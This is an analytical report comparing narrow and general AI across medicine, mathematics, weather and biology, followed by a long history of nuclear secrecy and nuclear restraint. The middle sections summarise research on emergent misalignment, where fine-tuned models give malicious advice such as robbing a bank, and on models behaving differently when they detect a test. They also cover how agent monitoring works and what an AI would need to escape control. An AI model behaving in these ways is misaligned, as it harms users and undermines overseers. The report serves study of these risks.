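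OpenEvidence had collected the data and paid the doctors, although none of the researchers worked for it. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only about 1% completed the survey. The researchers also gave the general models little guidance on how to answer, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, Oermann's group relied on AI models to grade HealthBench answers, and Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. The AI judges in their study generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, though, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The choice of questions may matter more, since a tool tuned for quick bedside questions can be the best at those and still lose on others. The researcher Adam Rodman told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

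Both studies tested how much it helps to adapt a language model for doctors. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* notes that the specialised tools are themselves based on large language models, so neither study compares a general model with a tool built without one. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

Results from other medical tests mostly favour large general models, at least for written questions. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on medical tests that a computer can grade and ranked the models by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, higher than Gemma 3, the general model Google adapted to make it, which scored 0.461. But Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 0.663. The gap was wider in *LiveMedBench* (2026), where GPT-5.2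 scored 39.2% and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%.

Results also depend on the kind of question. On *PsychiatryBench*, specialized medical models did well in structured exams, while general models were better at planning treatment and following a patient over time. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, doctors at several hospitals rated answers without knowing their source and preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to a system certified in Europe as a medical device.

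Specialized models have done better with images. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) tested Google's MedGemma models against several others, including Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Accuracy on | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 75.3% | 20.3% | 27.7% |
| Microscope images of tissue | 71.6% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
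| Skin conditions | 71.7% | 66.9% | 81.0% |

These are the company's own tests, and MedGemma had trained on other images from the same collections, which gave it an advantage. The lead may also be temporary. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, answered 45% of the exam correctly and did no better with the images than without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70%, and Gemini 3 Pro is better still at using the images.

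Specialized systems led general ones in mathematics for a while. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and one solution took three days. DeepMind also used Gemini, a general-purpose model, in developing both systems. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35, enough for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

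General models have extended their lead since then, as GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score shows. Specialized models still exist, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 2025, which writes proofs that a computer can check and solved 88.9% of a standard set of competition problems. But DeepSeek made it by training its general V3 model further. The strongest programming systems are also general models with extra training on code.

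### What decides which kind wins

If plentiful data and a clear way to score results were enough for narrow systems to outperform general ones, narrow systems should lead in every field that has both.

| Field | Plenty of data and a clear score? | Which is ahead | Does the specialist depend on a general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Specialist | No |
| Protein structure | Yes | Specialist | No |
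| Driving | Mostly | Specialist | Partly |
| Medical images | Often | Mixed, with general models improving | Yes, in MedGemma's case |
| Medical questions | Only for exams | Mostly general, but disputed | Yes, in MedGemma's case |
| Mathematics and coding | Yes | General | Usually |

Mathematics and coding are exceptions. General models outperform specialized ones in both, even though success is unusually easy to measure, since a proof checker can verify a proof and a computer can run a program. Developers can use a clear score to reward general models during training, so it helps those models as much as it helps specialized ones.

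A better guide to whether a narrow system needs a general model may be what the general model has learned before anyone specialises it. The text used to train language models contains a great deal of mathematics, code and medicine, and the ordinary reasoning they depend on. It contains very few atmospheric pressure readings or atomic coordinates, so a weather or protein model loses little by not training on it. General models, at least those of 2025, also seem to have learned relatively little that helps with retina photographs.

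This explanation rests on evidence from a handful of fields, and companies could weaken it by adding weather records or protein structures to the training of general models. No one has yet spent as much on a mathematics specialist trained from scratch as on a leading general model, which would be the fairest test. General models may be ahead partly because companies spend more on them, since they can earn money in so many fields.

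### Who would train the general model

Pruning, distillation and fine-tuning all start from a general model, and so does Bengio's plan, which uses a general model to generate training data for narrow experts. If these methods produce the best narrow tools, someone must still train the general model. A ban on training general models would not affect FGN or AlphaFold, but it would block the usual way of building medical assistants, coding tools and automated mathematicians.

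This is a much bigger problem for someone who wants no general models at all than for Aguirre, who would permit general systems of roughly human ability. Today's specialist systems are built from models such as Gemma 3, which fall well short of AGI. His plan would face this problem only if people came to want tools that developers could not build without a model above his limit.

A society could also stop training new general models and keep making tools from the ones it has. Developers can already download Gemma, Llama and other open-weight models. The tools would improve for a while as developers found better data and methods. But a specialist tool's quality depends heavily on the general model it is built from. In the tests by Warner and colleagues, medical training raised Gemma 3's win rate by about four percentage points and left it 16 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. A stronger general model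 would probably do more to close that gap than further medical training.

A few laboratories could supply all the tools, since one general model can be the starting point for thousands of narrow ones. Governments could inspect a few laboratories more easily than a whole industry. As under Bengio's plan, those laboratories would have to secure the general model. They would need to restrict who could query it as well as protect its weights. Distillation requires only a model's answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can spread advanced capabilities even when a developer keeps the weights secret. A customer with permission to collect training examples for a chemistry tool could use the same access to copy other skills, unless the laboratory checked the customer's queries.

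## Whether narrow tools are safe and stay narrow

Advocates of narrow AI expect a system that can do only one job to be safer than one that can do almost anything. Weather models support this view, since the worst they can do is give a bad forecast. Other narrow tools, such as models that design viruses, tools that people link together, and specialized models that developers make by retraining a general one, are harder to judge.

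### Danger within a single field

Biological design models can be dangerous without being general. They learn from protein or DNA sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and then propose new sequences. A design model such as RFdiffusion does the reverse of what AlphaFold does. The biologist specifies a shape or function, and the model proposes a protein that might have it. Models trained on DNA can propose whole genomes.

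In 2025, models of this kind, called Evo, designed working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used them to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team tested nearly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had resisted the natural virus the team started from. This is encouraging for doctors who hope to treat antibiotic-resistant infections with bacteriophages. Evo is narrow by any ordinary standard, because it cannot hold a conversation or browse the web.

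The worry is that somebody could use a similar model on viruses that infect people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, finds no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and a laboratory confirmed that it worked. The bacteriophage result doesn't show that designing one would be easy, because the natural bacteriophage has a genome of about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for a coronavirus, and researchers can safely test bacteriophages by the hundred. But the review warns that the gap between designing something biological and making it is narrowing. Some laboratories already connect design models to automated equipment that builds and tests proteins, then use the results to improve the models.

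Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This resembles the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried with language models, and it has the same weakness, which is that other people can train the model further because its weights are public. The September review therefore favours defence in depth, meaning several separate barriers, so that a single failure does not lead to disaster. Some barriers, such as screening DNA orders, don't involve AI.

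General models create a different biological risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A general model can explain a difficult procedure to a novice, while a design model can give an expert a sequence that nobody has seen before. Banning general models but keeping design models would therefore hinder novices but hardly affect experts.

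Advocates of narrow tools can fairly reply that a design model harms nobody until a person decides to use it. To escape human control, an AI system would probably have to understand that people might stop it, obtain money or computers, and deceive or outmanoeuvre the people in charge. Those are broad skills, and a genome model has none of them. This is a strong argument that narrow systems will not take over, but a person who misused a biological tool could still kill a very large number of people.

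### General systems made from narrow tools

A second problem is that people can connect narrow tools. Suppose a town council asks whether its buses should run later at night. A controller, a program that assigns work to other programs, sends the question to a planning tool, which breaks it into steps. A search tool finds passenger counts, wages and timetables. A coding tool writes a program to estimate how many people would use later buses and what the service would cost. The controller then combines the results into an answer.

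The same components could also compare heating systems for a school or analyse a chemistry experiment without being changed. Each tool does one kind of work, but many jobs consist of finding information, calculating something and deciding what to do next. The coding tool adds the most breadth because a program can be about any subject.

Drexler expected AI services to combine like this. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what it would mean for safety in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They call a group of agents "patchwork AGI" if it reaches general intelligence together although each member falls short of it. They expect cost to push companies toward such groups. A leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and use software to send each task to a suitable one. Shared standards for communication between agents make it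 cheaper to add another.

Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, as agents accumulate skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a much better controller. It might not need a controller, since agents could find and pay one another for help. People could also do what the agents can't, such as physical work that the agents request.

It is much less clear that the parts could all be narrow. In the bus example, some part of the system has to recognize that answering the question requires passenger counts, and notice if the search tool has found figures for the wrong town. General language models usually do this today. Mistakes also add up. If a job takes 20 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole job succeeds only about 36% of the time. Catching errors in many subjects requires some knowledge of those subjects, which a collection of narrow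 tools may lack.

The agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* are short of AGI but not necessarily narrow, and some could be copies of one general model with different tools. The patchwork argument is therefore a bigger problem for Aguirre's plan than for a plan with no general models, because Aguirre's plan permits modest general models and systems assembled from weaker components.

Regulators could treat the combination as a single product and test the controller and its tools together, just as aviation authorities certify a whole aircraft as well as its engines. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents, points out that checking each agent does not assure the safety of the whole system. Testing the combination would fill that gap.

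Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They propose that agents trade services inside a controlled environment, away from the open internet and the real financial system, and that people check what the agents produce before it affects anything outside.

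This would be fairly practical for a combination that one company sells. It would be much harder if a customer connected tools from ten suppliers, because no supplier would have tested the combination, and investigators might struggle to work out who was responsible for an accident. Someone could also download the tools and connect them at home, where no regulator would see the result.

### Coding tools and automated AI research

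A narrow tool that only writes code could still help people build AI that does much more, because AI systems are software. Coding tools already speed up AI research.

METR's main measure of AI progress is a model's 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon reflects the difficulty of tasks a model can do, not how long it works. A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

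The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that are easy to check. They estimate that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

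In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic studied its own research instead of predefined tasks. It estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

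To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages from July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it AI had automated. Because Anthropic used its own model to assess that model's contribution, the rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage.

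Supervision at this scale is mostly automated too. IT之家 reports that Claude's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those go to a person. Human supervision of a coding agent can therefore be much looser than Karnofsky's idea, in which a person reads each suggestion before acting on it.

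AI's share of the work does not show how much faster research is going. A better but rough guide is METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI's work on AI. However, outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

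The 27-hour figure is probably a poor measure of ordinary research. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a researcher often has to decide what is worth doing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts gave horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data did and 41 times as long as Google's did. METR's staff also asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

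These results make it less likely that coding tools can already run AI research alone. Advocates of narrow tools still face the difficulty, though, because a tool can greatly speed up research even if people still choose the direction.

A better defence is that Claude is a general model. Nobody has shown that a system trained only on code could do the same work, and the evidence on mathematics and programming suggests that general training helps. A society without general models might therefore have much weaker coding tools. A society that kept today's tools could restrict their use in AI research, as Amodei's waiting period does for Anthropic's newest model, or limit access to chips. Either rule would restrict what people do with a coding tool. Making the tool narrower would not prevent people from using it for AI research.

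### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning a general model for a narrow task may also change how it behaves outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues found an example in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do about boredom. It did so about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

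In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its answer included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They used 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

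Smaller models are affected too. Wang and colleagues cite another team's result in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and almost always remained coherent. OpenAI's researchers found a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers.

The controls help to explain what the models had learned.

| Training | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
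|---|---|
| Insecure code | Often malicious |
| Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | Little or none in the standard test |
| Insecure code, then 120 examples of secure code | About 0.1% misaligned |

In the teaching example, the code is just as flawed, but the request gives it a harmless purpose. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that a model trained this way still wrote insecure code about as often but did not become broadly misaligned. So flawed code alone does not seem to cause the misalignment. It seems to depend on what kind of assistant would write such code for a user who had not asked for flaws.

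Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside GPT-4o and found patterns of activity that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona" that was most active on speech by morally dubious people. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. Their explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that training it on harmful code makes the nastier ones more prominent, which affects its behavior on other subjects too.

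*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. The researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

The effect varies a lot. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on bad advice but mixed in ordinary conversations, and only one showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, bad health advice had a broad effect when it made up 25% of the training data, but insecure code needed to make up 75%. This suggests that a few wrong answers in a medical developer's data are unlikely to cause emergent misalignment.

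Researchers disagree about how often honest mistakes in training data would cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues saw it with ordinary human-written data only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site and saw some broad misalignment even with the highest-rated answers, and more with the lowest-rated ones. They also found that the better models learned the narrow data, the worse they generally behaved elsewhere, and changing the training schedule did not remove this tradeoff.

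The best reply for advocates of narrow AI is that all these experiments started with general language models. If emergent misalignment comes from characters that a model learned during broad pre-training, a weather model trained only on weather records cannot have it. The experiments are therefore evidence against adapting general models into medical assistants and coding tools, which is the usual way to build them, but not against training narrow models from scratch.

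The same distinction applies to the claim that narrow systems are easier to test. A weather model accepts one kind of input, and its forecasts are easy to check. An adapted language model can still respond to almost any text, so a medical exam covers only a small part of what it might do. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code for teaching scored close to zero for misalignment on the standard questions, but misbehaved on some of them when the researchers put them in a classroom setting like the one in its training data. GPT-4o did not show a comparable increase. Bengio and colleagues add that general models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which a weather model cannot do.

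Even a truly narrow tool can be hard to test if its mistakes or successes are dangerous. Forecasters can check a weather model against the next day's weather, but nobody could responsibly test a virus-design tool by making the human viruses it proposes.

### Which risks narrowness reduces

Narrowness reduces the risk of people losing control of an AI system more than it reduces other risks. It does so only if the developer trains the system solely for its own field and nobody connects it to a general controller. A chatbot sold as a legal assistant does not meet the first condition, because the company has narrowed its job but left most of its abilities in place. It may still be safer than an unrestricted agent, but only because of limits on its tools and permissions, which a company can change quickly.

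The risk of misuse, by contrast, depends on the tool's field. A tool specialized in virus design may need tighter control than a general assistant that is mediocre at everything. Narrow tools can also put people out of work or help a government watch its citizens, since neither requires a broad understanding of the world.

Coding is the most awkward field for the campaign against AGI. Coding tools are among the most useful that AI companies sell, and also the most likely to help somebody build the general system the campaign wants to prevent.

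## What nuclear weapons programmes show about restraint

The case for building only narrow tools assumes that societies can choose which technologies to build. Several states that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to. One scientist also foresaw the bomb years before it was built and tried to stop the knowledge behind it from spreading.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei and set off a chain reaction. If each fission caused two more, about 80 doublings would split roughly a kilogram of uranium.

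Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew which element would sustain it. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists responded coolly because they thought the reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted money from the patent and disliked secrecy on principle.

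By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

In March, both men's experiments showed that fission did release neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published the same finding. No one had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could keep going. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories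 in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues could hardly imagine every laboratory keeping to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany. A mistaken American news report added to his reluctance by suggesting that the Washington group had already announced his discovery.

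In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research. Weart thinks Szilard had come very close to success. Even so, a French promise might not have delayed research for long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that once Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, they each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

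Szilard had more success in 1940. A nuclear reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's measurements showed that carbon would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists then measured carbon wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because wartime Germany might have failed to make enough pure graphite anyway. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later called plutonium.

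In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy with Szilard at length, wrote to journal editors and offered to have a committee check papers on fission before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled American publication on the subject, without government involvement and more than a year before the United States entered the war.

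*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of research that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reports Katja Grace's verdict that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success. That seems fair, because he failed to hide the possibility of a chain reaction but helped to hide some details that made a bomb easier to build. The agreement also became possible only once most of its members feared the same enemy, Germany. They kept their results from Germany, and many of them went on to build the bomb themselves. Szilard had been urging the American government to support fission research since August 1939, when he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Roosevelt.

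### The race with Germany

The American effort remained small for three years. Ord estimates that it spent about $15 million before September 1942 and $1.8 billion over the next three years, as the Manhattan Project. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people.

The fear of a German bomb was strongest just before this expansion. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany's work. Compton assumed that German scientists knew as much as American ones and had started earlier. The assumption was reasonable because the two programmes were at a similar stage.

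That same month, German leaders decided against a crash programme. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, gives three reasons. The leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not promise that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Germany continued with modest reactor research, while the Americans began to build factories.

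The Allies learned this only gradually. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while contrary evidence remained unexplained. In February, the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he described the race in the past tense. In November, scientists who had followed the Allied armies into Europe examined German papers and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not soon have one.

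An example with invented numbers helps explain Groves's caution. If American leaders thought that a German monopoly on the bomb would be 100 times as bad as wasting the rest of the project's budget, a 2% chance of a German bomb would be enough to justify continuing. Spies could report that they had found no large German factory, but it was very hard to show that none existed. With stakes this high, intelligence was unlikely to stop the project until Germany surrendered.

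Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, once he saw there was no longer a race, and Wellerstein says he was the only one who did. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Officials had been considering Japan as a target since at least June 1943, when Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, told the president that the project's emphasis would shift if they planned to use the bomb against Japan instead of Germany.

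*Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. There is good evidence that fear of Germany got the project started and helped it grow. That fear is a much weaker explanation for the project's last year, when officials already doubted that they had a rival. By then they had nearly finished a very expensive weapon and were still fighting Japan.

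A decade also seems too long, or at least too uncertain. The essay argues that Congress would not have spent so much in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union relied on stolen American work. But British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet programme resumed in 1943. Bombs would also have become cheaper to make. Ord notes that after the war small teams built working centrifuges, which separated the uranium needed for a bomb about 50 times as efficiently as wartime methods. This fits Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as research continues, people will eventually reach a neglected capability by an easier route. The mistaken race probably made the bomb arrive years earlier, but there is little reason to think that nobody would have built it without the race.

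A few years' delay could still have mattered. Governments discussed international control of nuclear weapons after the war, without success. The essay suggests that it might have had a better chance if the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. That is speculation, but campaigners hope that delaying AGI would bring roughly the same benefit.

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when its intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about 40. The agencies had also underestimated the Soviet Union. In 1949 they thought it would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, and it tested one within months. A government that wants to know whether it is in a race therefore needs better evidence than its rival's apparent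 ability and ambition.

### What leaked to the Soviet Union

Soviet spies learned of the Allied work very early. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's report on the feasibility of a bomb, when American scientists were only just learning what the report contained. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages. Ord reports that historians often think spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

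Secrecy also revealed some information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb. In August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an account of the project that left out certain details. The first version mentioned by mistake that a reactor can produce substances that stop it from working. Officials removed that sentence from the second version, and Soviet readers who compared the two saw that the deleted sentence was important.

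The most valuable secret was that the bomb could work. Until 1945, a government had to risk enormous sums without knowing whether it would get a weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. The first state to build a new weapon shows every other state that it can be done, so restraint by the first builder may achieve more than secrecy afterwards.

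### How many states have tried

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Many people expected dozens of states to follow. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts these forecasts in Asterisk and notes that nine states have the bomb today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

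Matthijs Maas, who studies technological restraint, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Two datasets that researchers use to study the spread of nuclear weapons show what such a figure is based on. One comes from Bleek's *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (2017) and the other from Jo and Gartzke's *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* (2006).

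| Dataset | States that at least explored the idea | States that had a programme | States that acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek | 31 | 17 | 10 |
| Jo and Gartzke | Not counted | 21 | 9 by 2002 |

The ten states that Bleek lists as having acquired nuclear weapons are the nine that have them today plus South Africa, which gave its weapons up. Jo and Gartzke's data end before North Korea's first test in 2006.

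The numbers differ partly because researchers disagree about what a programme is. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which uses Bleek's data, counts a state as "considering" weapons if its leaders explore the possibility without launching a dedicated programme. A state is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to acquire weapons or the ability to build them at short notice. Governments rarely announce when they move from one to the other. Some also hedge, developing much of the technology while putting off the decision to build a bomb. Two summaries of Bleek's paper give different counts, one of 17 programmes and the other of 16.

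Which states count as having pursued or given up nuclear weapons depends on the definitions used. Jo and Gartzke leave out Australia because they regard its part in Britain's nuclear work as a British project. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) lists two periods of Australian nuclear development, from 1956 to 1961 and from 1967 to 1972. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up. Some lists count them as states that gave up the bomb, but Our World in Data does not, because they never had operational control of the weapons.

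In Bleek's data, 21 of the 31 states that explored nuclear weapons never acquired them, but ten of the 17 that launched a programme succeeded. Whether states usually abandon the bomb therefore depends on whether one counts all the states that explored the idea or only those that launched a programme. Most of the states that held back did so early, before committing themselves to a programme.

Not every state that failed to acquire nuclear weapons chose to stop. Eleven of Jo and Gartzke's 21 states have never acquired them. Germany and Japan lost the Second World War, United Nations inspectors destroyed Iraq's programme after the Gulf War of 1991, and Iran's case is unresolved. The other seven, Sweden, Yugoslavia, Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Romania, gave up their programmes, as did South Africa after it had built weapons. These eight reversals among 21 programmes are still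 enough to refute Healey's rule. The lists may also miss some cases because, as Maas points out, a project that officials considered and quietly dropped leaves little trace.

### Four reversals

Sweden never built a nuclear bomb, though by 1968 it could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years, according to Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). Most of its military nuclear research dealt with protection against an attack, but its defence research institute had also studied how to produce a bomb. Jonter's reasons why Sweden gave up the idea include growing public opposition, American pressure and stronger international norms. Sweden's plans for civilian nuclear power also conflicted with keeping the military option open. Wennstrom, writing in The Spectator, emphasises the risk of a split in the governing Social Democratic party, the cost to the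 armed forces and an American promise of nuclear protection.

In August 1968 Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Decades later, Sweden's nuclear regulator, SKI, commissioned a history of the country's weapons research. *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden* explains that SKI would add the history to Sweden's official declaration under the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspection rules. Sweden was therefore partly checking itself, though it gave outsiders a detailed record they could check.

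South Africa began studying nuclear explosives in 1971, had its first weapon in 1979 and eventually built six. President F. W. de Klerk stopped production in November 1989 and ordered officials to dismantle the weapons in February 1990. The danger that had helped to justify the weapons was fading, because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation. Some observers suspect that the white government did not want to leave the bombs to a government elected by the black majority.

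South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons without outside observers. It joined the NPT in 1991 but revealed the programme only in 1993. IAEA inspectors then used factory records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium the country had produced, compared that estimate with the amount it still had, and found no sign that any was missing. They could do this because a bomb needs a physical material that factories produce in measurable amounts, and because the government cooperated.

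Argentina and Brazil may never have wanted the bomb. Jo and Gartzke count both as having weapons programmes until 1990. Argentina was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant, and Brazil's armed forces ran projects that the IAEA could not inspect. Monteiro and Debs find little evidence that either country saw the other as a threat. When Argentina's plant became public in 1983, it was working on uranium enriched to about 20%, well below the roughly 90% that Monteiro and Debs give as the level for weapons. The two governments had also jointly opposed treaties they considered unfair. In this account, they mainly wanted independence in nuclear technology.

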